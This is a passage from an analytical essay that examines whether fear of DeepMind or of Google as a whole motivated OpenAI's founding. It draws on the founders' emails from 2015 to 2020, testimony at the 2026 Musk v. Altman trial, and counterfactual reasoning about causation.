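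Musk first asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes". Altman confirmed at 12:15 that he had. Twenty minutes later Altman reported that the recruits felt great and were saying things like "bring on the deepmind offers", because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. The news was due out at 1:30.

Altman was repeating what he had heard about offers DeepMind had not yet made. His messages are good evidence that he expected DeepMind to compete for staff, but weaker evidence that it planned to. They came too late to explain the founding of OpenAI, because by then he had the people, the money and an announcement ready. He describes DeepMind as a bidder for researchers, but Google Brain, where Sutskever worked, had at least as much to lose.

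That afternoon Musk congratulated the team and told them they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin by organizations you know well". He probably meant Google and Facebook, which he had also named in his email about the $1 billion.

#### What the founders left out in public

OpenAI's launch text (OpenAI, 2015) does not mention Google or DeepMind. Altman had privately wanted to create the first general AI, but the founders wrote that they hoped to grow into "a leading research institution", which could mean one of several. They wanted it to be there when human-level AI came within reach. They also dropped the language about concentration that had appeared in both drafts and wrote that AI should be "broadly and evenly distributed". They replaced the drafts' admission that the pay was low with an admission that the work was difficult.

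A larger difference, on safety, is that the launch text has no board veto over dangerous releases, which Altman had proposed in November after proposing a second key in October. The founders wrote that they would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. A reader in December 2015 would have thought OpenAI more committed to openness than its founders were in private.

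The only hint of a limit was the word "safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reposted the text on the day of the launch with the wording "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same phrase. In the copy now on OpenAI's website, the phrase ends at "as possible". It is not clear who changed it, or when.

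The launch text does not mention Google, but that is weak evidence that the founders were unconcerned about it. Brockman wanted to look neutral so that he could recruit and collaborate widely, and many of the people he wanted worked at Google or had friends there. Naming Google as the enemy would have made it harder to talk to them.

In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy about the launch, the two co-chairs were a little less guarded. Musk said he had been concerned about AI for some time, and that conversations with Altman, Hoffman, Thiel and others had led to the idea of a nonprofit (excerpted in Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread*). Altman contrasted OpenAI with a for-profit company such as Google, according to Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, an essay that quotes the interview at length. He therefore named Google publicly, but as an example of a company with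 shareholders to enrich, a description that would fit almost any large firm.

### Which Google they meant

The table sorts the documents by the rival that the writer named and by the sense in which he most likely meant it.

| Date in 2015 | Writer and reader | Rival named | Most likely sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May | Altman to Musk | Google | Unclear |
| 24 June | Altman to Musk | None | |
| October | Altman and Musk | None | |
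| 20 November | Altman and Musk | None | |
| 22 November | Musk to Brockman and Altman | Google and Facebook | Money and staff |
| About 22 November | Musk to Altman | DeepMind | DeepMind's programme |
| 23–24 November | Musk and Brockman | None | |
| 8 December | Musk and Altman | None ("the few") | |
| 11 December, before the launch | Altman to Musk | DeepMind | Money and staff |
| 11 December, after the launch | Musk to the team | "Organizations you know well" | Money and staff |

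Nothing in the table falls clearly under Google's leaders. None of these emails mentions Page, whereas Fortune (2026) described Musk as testifying that the whole story of OpenAI came from Page's insult. This is only weak evidence against Musk's version. *OpenAI Email Archives* contains no emails between 24 June and 20 November, and the October exchange fills only part of that gap. If the quarrel took place on 18 July, as Tegmark remembers, it fell within the gap. Musk could also have complained about Page over dinner, where he often talked about AI.

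Altman's first email matters most because it started the project, but it is also the hardest document to interpret, since he could have meant DeepMind or Google as a whole. The phrase "do it first" suggests DeepMind, because "it" was AI powerful enough for Altman to have wondered about stopping humanity from developing it, and DeepMind was the part of Google that advertised the aim of building such AI. But Altman did not use the name "DeepMind", though he knew it and was writing to a former DeepMind investor who would have understood it at once. He also went straight on to discuss the fifty best researchers, which suggests he was thinking about talent, and Google had plenty of talented researchers outside DeepMind.

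Altman may not have distinguished DeepMind from the rest of Google. On 11 December he attributed the whole recruiting fight to DeepMind, although the recruit Musk asked about worked for Google Brain. If he used the names that loosely, "Google" in May could easily have included DeepMind. Musk's "DeepMind" in November could also have meant Google's AI work in general, but that seems less likely because Musk, as a former investor in DeepMind, had more reason than Altman to know the difference.

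One good piece of evidence from 2015 therefore supports the premise that the founders mainly feared DeepMind. Musk wrote it about six months after Altman's proposal. He became much more outspoken about DeepMind in 2016, but by then OpenAI existed and was competing with it. The documents show that Altman was worried about Google, but not which part of it.

Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about DeepMind, sees a closer connection. He told Persuasion that the early discussions between Musk and Altman were all about "being more safe than DeepMind", and called this "a competitive safety thing". In the emails, Altman brought up safety in June, October and November and proposed ways to enforce it. But neither he nor Musk compared OpenAI's safety with DeepMind's, unless one counts the ring, which was about power. Mallaby may have learned more from interviews. The emails alone support only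 the vaguer claim that both men wanted to be safe and at least one of them thought DeepMind's approach was wrong.

### A pitch to a donor, and a selection by lawyers

Altman had a reason to mention Google to Musk whether or not he was worried about it himself. He wanted money and a famous name to help with recruiting, and Musk had tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind less than two years earlier. An email proposing that "someone other than Google" build AI was likely to interest him. In these documents, Altman made all his private remarks about Google or DeepMind to Musk. His comment to Levy is a small exception because he was speaking to a wider audience, although Musk took part in the same interview.

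Altman may still have been sincere about Google. People often pitch a project to someone who already shares their reasons for it, and he might have chosen Musk because they agreed about Google. An email in which Altman gave the same reason to somebody with no grudge against Google would help to settle the question. The June plan is weak evidence against his sincerity. Once Musk had shown interest, Altman wrote at length about mission, pay and governance without mentioning Google again. He might have dropped the subject because he had raised it only to interest Musk, or because both men took their view of Google for granted.

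Musk's Freemind email is stronger evidence of motive. He expected to pay for the project, so he had little need to flatter Altman, and he was explaining why he would spend time on it that he owed to two other companies. He may have been exaggerating, as he often does, but he had no obvious reason to invent a dislike of DeepMind in a private email about names.

Lawyers also chose which emails became public, and at trial Judge Gonzalez Rogers limited both sides to the exhibits they had listed in advance (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman Mar 16 2026*, 2026). An email that helped neither side's case was unlikely to reach the jury, even if it would have revealed a lot about DeepMind.

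A reader who saw only one side's selection of the November emails would get the wrong idea of what Musk wanted that month. On the 20th he suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it. OpenAI put that email on its website and wrote in the heading that he had questioned the nonprofit. A few days later, in the Freemind email, he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", meaning a charity under American tax law. According to Digital Today, Musk's side submitted the Freemind emails at trial.

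The main text of OpenAI's March 2024 post quotes Musk's email about the $1 billion, but an ellipsis after "hopeless" replaces his comparison with Google and Facebook. OpenAI was probably just shortening the quotation. It had no obvious wish to hide the rivalry, since the same post describes Musk leaving in 2018, saying that Google and DeepMind needed a serious competitor. The post was about who had promised how much, but the words it cut are the ones that matter for the founders' motives.

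Neither side gained by playing down Google, so neither had much reason to look for emails in which the founders gave other motives, such as wanting to work with particular colleagues or expecting AI to make YC's start-ups richer.

Only three of the eleven founders, Musk, Altman and Brockman, wrote the emails quoted here. Musk heard what the recruits said about DeepMind offers only through Altman, who wanted permission to raise their pay and had an interest in describing them as loyal.

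Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher, reported to Hassabis. After a large batch of the emails came out in November 2024, he wrote that most of the founders' claims about DeepMind were "absolute rubbish". DeepMind's staff were "simply scientists" who had opened their laboratories to the people now accusing them, he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). He was defending his old colleagues, and he may not have known what Hassabis and Page discussed. Even if he is entirely right, the evidence about motive doesn't change, because Musk could have helped found OpenAI out of a mistaken fear of DeepMind.

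## What later emails and court testimony add

Musk wrote about DeepMind far more often after OpenAI's launch than before it. Hassabis is an "absolutely huge" theme of the lawsuit's documents, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, but nearly all the messages about him date from 2016 or later. By then Musk was funding a competitor and had seen DeepMind's program AlphaGo succeed, so he had reasons for alarm that he did not have when Altman proposed the laboratory. The founders also usually mentioned DeepMind to each other while asking for something, such as higher salaries, a new corporate structure or a merger.

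### Musk's alarm in 2016

On 19 February 2016, ten weeks after the launch, Musk told Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that the probability of DeepMind creating "a deep mind", by which he presumably meant AGI, rose every year. In the email, reprinted in *OpenAI Email Archives*, he wrote that it might not pass 50% within two or three years but would probably pass 10%, given DeepMind's resources. He added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, so the estimate was partly a way of telling the others to hurry. Sutskever replied, without mentioning DeepMind, that nobody could build AGI yet because the field lacked key ideas, and that these came from top people more than from massive computer clusters.

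Three days later Musk was more emotional in a reply to Brockman, who had asked how much OpenAI should pay recruits and had listed competitors' offers. Facebook had verbally offered Zaremba about $1.25 million a year. Google was paying Ian Goodfellow, a Google Brain researcher whom Brockman wanted to hire, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. DeepMind had offered Schulman $250,000, the lowest of the competing figures. Musk nevertheless said that without the best people OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind". He said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

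Musk had seen figures that pointed to Facebook and Google Brain, but he still answered with DeepMind. This is good evidence that he feared DeepMind in particular and was not just using its name to mean Google. His phrase about one mind also closely resembles the "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach" in his Freemind email from November 2015. He made the same complaint shortly before and shortly after OpenAI's launch, so his objection to DeepMind was at least as old as OpenAI.

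Musk may not have felt this strongly before. DeepMind had published AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui in January, and Musk wrote in February that DeepMind was "obviously making major progress". He also now had his own laboratory, OpenAI, to compare with DeepMind, and OpenAI was behind.

Musk told Brockman and Sutskever in another email that a dinner with Hassabis had been "extremely alarming". He wrote that DeepMind was playing the Super Bowl while OpenAI was playing the Puppy Bowl, a television parody in which puppies run around a miniature football field. Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head* dates the email to 2016 but puts the dinner before OpenAI's founding. Both can be right only if Musk waited at least three weeks to tell his colleagues about a dinner that had alarmed him, which seems unlike him. He also writes as if OpenAI is already competing, so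 the dinner probably took place in 2016 too. The date matters because an earlier dinner would mean that Hassabis had frightened Musk in person while Musk was still deciding how much to commit. Without a firm date, it is safer to treat the email as evidence about 2016.

In April 2016, *The New York Times* asked Musk to respond to Mark Zuckerberg's comments about people who feared AI, and he explained why he had founded OpenAI. He wrote that AI's power should be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person", and that "That is why we created OpenAI". He was writing for publication and did not mention Google or DeepMind. The only company he named was Microsoft, whose chatbot he cited as an example of how quickly AI could turn bad. But he wrote this only four months after the launch and long before the founders fell out, so it deserves more weight than what he said in court.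 It suggests that he objected to concentrated power in general and that DeepMind was the case that worried him most.

### The case for a for-profit company

Field lists a December 2016 email in which Musk told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up. He wrote that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been "the wrong move" because people felt less urgency. He did not say that a nonprofit would have too little money.

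In June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk why competing in AI research had become more expensive. He said researchers had recently learned to combine hundreds of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips they use to train neural networks, in a single experiment. Before that, Google's extra machines had only let it run more experiments than a university could, which Sutskever did not consider a great advantage. Now a company with a large cluster could run a much bigger experiment in the same time. He thought the smallest cluster that could compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

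In July Sutskever estimated that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000 GPUs and Google Brain about 100,000, compared with OpenAI's 600. He thought DeepMind allowed each researcher 50 and had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo, and he had heard that Brain's researchers sometimes used up DeepMind's quotas. He was guessing about competitors, although he had worked at Google Brain until the end of 2015. If he was roughly right, most of the hardware that OpenAI had to match belonged to Google Brain rather than DeepMind.

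Sutskever wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, which he thought would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. A nonprofit with wealthy backers could afford that, but his longer-term plans were much more expensive. He wanted OpenAI to have the best results in the field every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage", and he thought AGI might require up to $10 billion of hardware.

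The founders therefore had two reasons to raise billions. AGI might cost that much to build even without competitors, and OpenAI might need to match Google's spending. Brockman's notes from November 2017, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), suggest that the need was not immediate. He put the upper limit for 2018 at $150 million and wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". Two months earlier, Altman had said that Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in effective altruism, might donate $100 million if OpenAI remained a nonprofit, though Karnofsky had not firmly committed. The donation could perhaps have paid for most of 2018, but it would not have been enough to keep up with Google for a decade.

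The founders had reasons besides Google to change course. After reading in July 2017 that China planned to lead the world in AI, Musk wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and said this was perhaps another reason to change course.

Altman gave the jury a different explanation in 2026, tracing the need for money to OpenAI's 2017 victory over top human players at the video game Dota 2 (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Sutskever had already made the argument in June and July, when he was telling Musk that the program needed another month to beat everyone. The victory may have convinced the others, or given them something to show investors, but the founders had already been discussing a for-profit company. Musk's lawyer challenged the claim that OpenAI could not remain a charity, pointing out that Stanford had raised $3 billion. Altman replied that he did not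 believe he could have raised $200 billion for a nonprofit.

#### The "AGI dictatorship" letter

The founders agreed that OpenAI needed more money but disagreed about who would control the company that raised it. A draft from September 2017 gave Musk 51.2% of the shares and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each. Musk also wanted initial control. He said he would give it up later but would not sign a contract promising to, according to Altman's testimony reported in Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

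On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They said that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They wrote that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, and that it would therefore be a mistake to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

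Brockman and Sutskever's letter to Musk contains the clearest statement in the emails released so far that founders other than Musk feared Hassabis. The statement is only three words long ("So do we"), and the letter was meant to persuade Musk, who already had that fear. They may have been sincere, but the letter doesn't show that either of them felt the same way in 2015. They also named Hassabis and not Larry Page, whose company owned DeepMind. If Hassabis was the danger, Google's ownership mattered less than Musk had thought when he tried to stop the sale.

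Altman used OpenAI's purpose against Musk in much the same way. Courthouse News' *Altman testifies Musk wanted control of OpenAI* quotes an email in which he told his co-founders that no one person should control the first AGI and that "the reason we started OpenAI is so that wouldn't happen". He probably wrote it during the same dispute. The email is better evidence of his motives than his testimony because he wrote it years before the lawsuit. But he was already arguing against Musk's demands, and he did not mention Google or DeepMind.

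### Tesla as the counterweight

According to OpenAI, Musk began to argue a few weeks after the talks collapsed that OpenAI should merge with Tesla. The other founders preferred even the existing nonprofit to a merger. In the notes from 6 November that OpenAI published, Brockman worries about competition from a laboratory that Musk might start inside Tesla, but DeepMind is not mentioned.

OpenAI says that in mid-January 2018 Musk supported a plan to raise $10 billion by selling a cryptocurrency token and told the others they had solved the long-term funding problem. On 31 January, Karpathy sent him a chart of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Google had submitted 83, and the top universities 20 to 30 each. Within an hour, Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". If OpenAI's account is right, Musk's view of its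 prospects changed in about two weeks, too little time for Google's lead to have grown much.

Karpathy wrote that night that Google's parent company, Alphabet, could easily afford DeepMind even if DeepMind earned nothing. DeepMind had cost about $250 million to run in 2016, not counting computing, and Alphabet had made a profit of about $20 billion. Google also had Google Brain, its own chips and about a third of all research in the field. The main algorithms had changed little since the 1990s, he wrote, so progress depended mostly on computing and data. OpenAI could not match Google's spending, and by publishing its research it might be helping Google for free. A for-profit OpenAI could attract investors but would lose time building a product. With OpenAI's help, Tesla could instead finish its self-driving system, sell more cars and use the proceeds to pay for AI research.

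Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman and called Tesla "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google". He thought the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small even with Tesla.

Karpathy had a conflict of interest in recommending Tesla, because he worked there. Musk had hired him away from OpenAI in June 2017 to work on Tesla's computer vision. His figures were reasonable, and his point about Google's income did not depend on his job. But he wrote that he could see nothing besides Tesla that might reach Google's scale of funding within a decade, and OpenAI eventually got $13 billion from Microsoft.

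Brockman answered Musk the same day and reached the opposite conclusion. He wanted to expand OpenAI, try to keep it a nonprofit and avoid risking the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". He compared OpenAI's results with DeepMind's, rather than its money with Google's as Karpathy had. He counted only two major demonstrations of working AI systems in the previous five years, DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero and OpenAI's Dota player.

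The messages about Hassabis became more extreme as Musk left. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, then Musk's liaison to OpenAI and later the mother of four of his children, texted him that a good future was very unlikely "if someone doesn't slow Demis down". She told Musk he underestimated his own ability to do it. Musk doubted he could do so meaningfully. In July she passed on a rumour that some DeepMind employees met in a London coffee shop without their phones because they thought Hassabis might spy on their messages. She said she had heard it from Altman and another friend.

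Zilis had reason to agree with Musk, and her rumour is weak evidence about DeepMind. It is slightly better evidence about Altman, who seems to have taken an interest in Hassabis by 2018. In March 2019 Altman texted Musk to offer "mild Demis updates". Nando de Freitas, the former DeepMind researcher who called the founders' claims rubbish, complained that DeepMind had opened its laboratories to them, "especially Elon", and that they had abused its openness (full statement in The Decoder). If that is true, Musk had seen more of DeepMind than most outsiders, but de Freitas still thought Musk had misjudged it.

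### Microsoft's money

In November 2018, Musk told Gabe Newell, the co-founder of the video game company Valve, that he no longer thought OpenAI could be "an effective counterweight to Google/Deepmind" and that he was trying to build one at Tesla. On 26 December he wrote to OpenAI's leaders that it had a 0% chance of being relevant to "DeepMind/Google" without dramatic changes. He said that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately and that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of Hassabis. Altman thought OpenAI had a good plan for raising the money but was carrying it out too slowly, and he asked to meet.

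Nine days earlier, Altman had told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. So OpenAI had been renting computers from the company it was meant to counterbalance. Its leaders evidently did not think Google was so dangerous that they had to stop doing business with it immediately. OpenAI also had an ordinary reason to be interested in Microsoft, which was price. In September 2016 Microsoft had offered $60 million of computing for $10 million if OpenAI helped promote its products, and Musk said the terms made him nauseous.

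OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019. The draft announcement that Altman emailed to Musk capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money and said OpenAI would need many billions of dollars for computing and staff. It mentioned growing investment in computing across the field but named no competitor. In the same email, Altman told Musk that he was discussing a multibillion-dollar investment, which fits the deal he later made with Microsoft.

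In October 2020, Altman cited DeepMind to defend OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. Musk had publicly complained that Microsoft had captured OpenAI through its exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3. Altman texted him that there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars". He still thought Microsoft was the best way to get the money with the least compromise.

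Altman had a reason to choose that argument: he was trying to calm Musk, who had written almost the same sentence about Google in 2018 and had called OpenAI hopeless for lack of money. The text shows that Altman expected Musk to accept the rivalry as a justification. It is less clear that the rivalry was Altman's main reason, because OpenAI wanted to build AGI and would have needed a lot of computing power anyway.

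The founders feared Google but disagreed about how to structure OpenAI in response. Musk used that fear to argue for a merger with Tesla, which he ran, and Altman used it to argue for taking Microsoft's money. Brockman and Sutskever were worried enough about Google to want billions of dollars, but they used the same fear to argue against Musk's demand for control. The rivalry probably led OpenAI's leaders to abandon a pure nonprofit sooner and seek larger sums, but the choice of Microsoft over Tesla depended much more on who would control OpenAI.

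### The witnesses in 2026

Musk told the jury that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, and that "There was no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). These advantages belonged to Google as a whole, as did the influence of Larry Page, whose remarks Musk gave as his reason for founding OpenAI. Musk was also exaggerating, since in November 2015 he had worried about looking hopeless next to Google or Facebook, and Facebook had enough money to offer Zaremba $1.25 million a year.

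Musk's case depended on persuading the jury that he meant to create a charity. He said he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit company and chose not to (Quartz, 2026). But in November 2015 he had suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. When OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked about his emails on the subject, Musk said the questions were "designed to trick me", according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*.

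Savitt argued that Musk cared about beating Google and not about OpenAI's nonprofit status. The emails support the claim about nonprofit status, since Musk doubted the nonprofit form within a year of the launch. They do not show that he merely wanted to win, because someone who sincerely feared a DeepMind dictatorship would also have given up the nonprofit if he thought it was slowing OpenAI down. Savitt made a better point when, according to Axios, he implied that Musk's safety concerns grew sharper whenever somebody else was in charge. Musk objected to Page, then to Hassabis, and later to Altman, but was comfortable with a majority stake for himself.

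Brockman's testimony fitted Savitt's argument. He said Musk had brought up Hassabis "many, many times" in OpenAI's early years and was "very consistent and fixated". He also recalled a dinner about AI with Musk and Altman where the first thing he remembered Musk asking was, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" Digitpatrox does not date the dinner. If it was one of the 2015 dinners where the founders discussed the new laboratory, Musk was already talking about Hassabis with future colleagues.

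Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) values Brockman's OpenAI stake at almost $30 billion, so he had a lot to lose if Musk won. A jury that thought Musk was obsessed with a competitor would be less likely to see him as a betrayed donor. But Musk's own emails confirm he was preoccupied with DeepMind, at least from 2016. The question about evil is harder to verify, because it is a memorable line from perhaps ten years ago, reported by a person Musk was suing.

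Altman's honesty was an issue in the trial. Several former colleagues testified that he had misled people, and Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026)). Altman's statements about his motives in 2015 therefore need support from other sources. His email about no one person controlling AGI provides some, but it dates from the quarrel with Musk. His account of Musk's departure is easier to believe. He testified that Musk left because he no longer thought OpenAI could be a serious counterweight to DeepMind (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026)), and Musk had told Newell almost the same thing. That explanation leaves out the fight over control, which Altman described at length elsewhere in his testimony.

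Sutskever may be the most useful witness on why a researcher would join OpenAI, because he had helped dismiss Altman in 2023 and had since left. He testified that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Brockman's email of February 2016, which mentions the large numbers that Google "threw at Ilya", supports this. Sutskever attributed his commitment to OpenAI's mission, which he called larger than its structure. His stake of about $7 billion gave him a reason to defend the new structure, but it can't explain why he gave up so much money in 2015 to join a nonprofit. He evidently believed in the project, but neither his reported testimony nor his emails from OpenAI's first months give fear of DeepMind as his reason for joining.

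### DeepMind or Google

Judging by the later evidence, Musk probably feared DeepMind most. He named it when he wrote about who might rule the world, both before and after OpenAI's launch, and he brought it up even when Brockman's figures pointed to other companies. In his testimony he emphasized Google and Page more, but his emails are more reliable because he wasn't trying to persuade a jury when he wrote them.

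The evidence about the other founders is much weaker. Brockman and Sutskever took up the fear of Hassabis in 2017, while negotiating with Musk, and Altman did not clearly cite DeepMind as a reason for a major decision until 2020. They probably learned some of this fear from Musk. Altman's phrase "someone other than Google" in May 2015 is still ambiguous, because he later used "DeepMind" where Musk had written "Google" and seems not to have cared much about the difference. The second premise is therefore probably true of Musk, OpenAI's largest early donor, but unproven for Altman, who proposed the laboratory.

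Musk seems to have been most afraid of DeepMind's ambition to build AGI once Google was paying for it. OpenAI's founders tended to name DeepMind or Hassabis when they worried about power, and Google when they compared money, computers or published papers. But even Musk found the two hard to separate, and by the end of 2018 he wrote "DeepMind/Google". DeepMind rented computers from Google Brain, and Alphabet could cover DeepMind's costs with a small part of its profit. Facebook also had plenty of money and GPUs, but in the released emails no founder warned that Zuckerberg might create an AGI dictatorship. Musk had been willing to own shares in DeepMind while it was small and independent.

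## Whether OpenAI would have been founded anyway

Even if Musk's fear of DeepMind pushed him to help found OpenAI, the founding may not have depended on that fear. Altman or somebody else might have started much the same laboratory for other reasons. Judging whether they would have requires comparing what happened with what could have happened instead, and philosophers of causation have some useful terms for this.

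### Causes and their substitutes

Under the but-for test, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Suppose a gardener leaves a greenhouse window open on a frosty night and the tomatoes die. The open window caused the loss if the tomatoes would have lived with the window closed. Courts use this test in negligence cases, and the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on a version of it in 1973.

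The test gives odd answers when a cause has a substitute. In overdetermination, an outcome has several causes, each of which would have been enough on its own. For example, if two campfires spread and reach a cabin at the same moment, either fire alone would have burned it down. But when applied to each fire separately, the test implies that neither fire burned the cabin.

In preemption, one cause produces an outcome before a second cause can. For example, two children throw stones at a bottle. One stone smashes it, and the other would have smashed it a second later. The child whose stone hit the bottle clearly broke it, even though it would have been broken without her.

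OpenAI's founding would be a case of overdetermination if its founders feared both DeepMind and Google Brain, and either fear alone would have made them act. It would be a case of preemption if one of the founders had another AI project in mind and dropped it because of OpenAI. In both cases, DeepMind could be a cause of OpenAI, but the premise that OpenAI would not have existed without DeepMind would be false. How to divide credit between causes that could have replaced each other is a separate problem.

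### Three histories without DeepMind at Google

DeepMind could have ended up outside Google in several ways, and OpenAI's founders would have seen a different rival in each.

In one scenario, DeepMind stays independent because Musk and Luke Nosek, or another investor, raise the money the two were seeking in 2013. Google still has Larry Page, Google Brain and its data centres, so Musk and Altman can still see it as a rival, but there is also an AGI laboratory that Google doesn't own. When Altman writes that someone other than Google should build AI first, Musk can reply that DeepMind is already trying. Altman might still object that DeepMind is an ordinary company, because he wanted the technology to belong to the world through a nonprofit.

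*Another company buys DeepMind.* Facebook is the obvious candidate, since it courted DeepMind before the sale. Musk would then have seen DeepMind pursue its ambitions under Mark Zuckerberg, who took Musk's fears about AI no more seriously than Page did and publicly called them "hysterical" in 2016. Altman would have had two giants to worry about instead of one. Raising money might have been a little harder, since Peter Thiel, one of OpenAI's launch donors, sat on Facebook's board.

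*Nobody founds DeepMind.* Hassabis would not have warned Musk about AI while running a company that was trying to build it, and there would have been no Atari results to impress outsiders. Google Brain would still have been one of the best AI groups in the world. But OpenAI's founders would have had much less reason to think that any large company was seriously trying to build AGI, so Google would have looked strong but less alarming. Hassabis and Legg would presumably have worked on AI somewhere else, possibly at Google.

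Only the first two histories address what would have happened if Google had not bought DeepMind. In the third, DeepMind never existed, so it tests a larger claim. Of the first two, a sale to another buyer seems more likely than independence, because DeepMind needed a richer backer.

### Altman before the email to Musk

Altman was afraid of AI before he proposed a laboratory to Musk in May 2015. *Technology predictions*, a blog post he wrote earlier that year, lists confident but mistaken claims about aircraft, X-rays and nuclear energy. The list ends with the claim that superhuman machine intelligence is "prima facie ridiculous", which Altman attributed to "Many otherwise smart people, 2015".

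Altman had just published two longer posts on the subject. In the first, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He wrote that a machine would not have to be hostile to be dangerous, since it might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, the way people wash bacteria off their hands. He recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the topic.

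Neither post names Google or DeepMind. But Altman wrote in a footnote that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, had gone better than he expected, and gave the example of software beating humans at video games it had never seen. He almost certainly meant DeepMind's Atari work, so DeepMind had helped convince him that AI was making progress, though it had published its first Atari results before Google bought it.

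At that point, Altman's answer to the danger was a new American agency that would watch companies working on superhuman AI, require safeguards and fund groups that complied. He thought regulation would not let other countries overtake the United States, because American companies had a "huge head start and density of talent". A few months later, he hoped that Google would not be the first of those companies to build such AI. His posts on regulation show why he wanted to do something about AI, but not yet why he would build it himself. He may already have been close to that idea, since he wrote that regulation should "speed up the good guys" and that a great deal would depend on the first superhuman machine.

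The idea of a laboratory may also be older than the email to Musk. In *My path to OpenAI*, Brockman writes that he asked Altman for advice when he was about to leave the payments company Stripe, and Altman told him, "We've been thinking about spinning up an AI lab through YC." This conversation took place before June 2015, and possibly before the email of 25 May. If so, Altman had the idea without Musk, although he could still have had Google in mind.

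In October, Altman (2015) announced in *YC Research* a nonprofit laboratory for work that start-ups do badly, such as research that takes a very long time, research on open-ended questions, and developing technology that "shouldn't be owned by any one company". He promised $10 million of his own money and said he would announce the first research group within a month or two. In an interview that week, reposted by the blog Technochrone (2015), he said he was pleasantly surprised by "how many very rich people and large organizations" had offered to give.

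YC Research's first group was going to be the AI laboratory. *Introducing YC AI*, apparently the draft announcement that Brockman sent to Musk on 22 November, lists Sutskever as research director and Brockman as chief technology officer, and reports more than $100 million in commitments. It lists Musk as a donor and one of four advisers. The draft compares AGI to the International Space Station, as something humankind should build and the world should own, and does not mention a competitor.

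YC Research is weaker evidence of an independent plan than it seems, because Altman had been working on the AI laboratory for months by October and may have set up YC Research partly to house it. Still, most of his public reasons for creating YC Research were about poor funding for basic research, and they would have applied no matter who owned DeepMind.

Altman testified in 2026 that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead that trying would be hopeless, according to ABC7 News. If so, DeepMind's presence at Google discouraged him as well as motivating him, and he might have been more willing to try if Google had been weaker. He had some reason to exaggerate, since a jury may sympathise with an underdog, but his account is plausible because a large lead can make a rival both more frightening and harder to challenge.

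### Musk's other reasons to worry

By the spring of 2015 Musk had read *Superintelligence*, attended the Puerto Rico conference and heard Page's opinions about digital life. He could have done all of this if Facebook had owned DeepMind, and most of it if DeepMind had never existed.

In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to Tegmark's Future of Life Institute for research on AI safety, and he later took his concerns to President Obama. His worries about AI in general led him to pay for research and ask for regulation, while his worries about who would control it led him to try to buy DeepMind and later to back OpenAI. This suggests that he would not have paid for a competitor without a particular rival whose owner he distrusted. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because as far as anyone knows, nobody had offered him a laboratory to back in January 2015.

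Some readers of the released emails think that Musk would have found another reason to start OpenAI if Page had not insulted him. In their view, people like Musk want to do whatever seems most important and believe they can do it better than anyone else. Musk's fear of Hassabis seems to support this, because Hassabis's public views about humanity are quite ordinary.

Musk bought shares in DeepMind, joined Google's safety council and, at first, let Altman and Brockman do most of the work at OpenAI. This counts against these readers' view, which implies that he would have had little interest in improving somebody else's project. But he tended to give up on other people's projects when he could not influence them enough.

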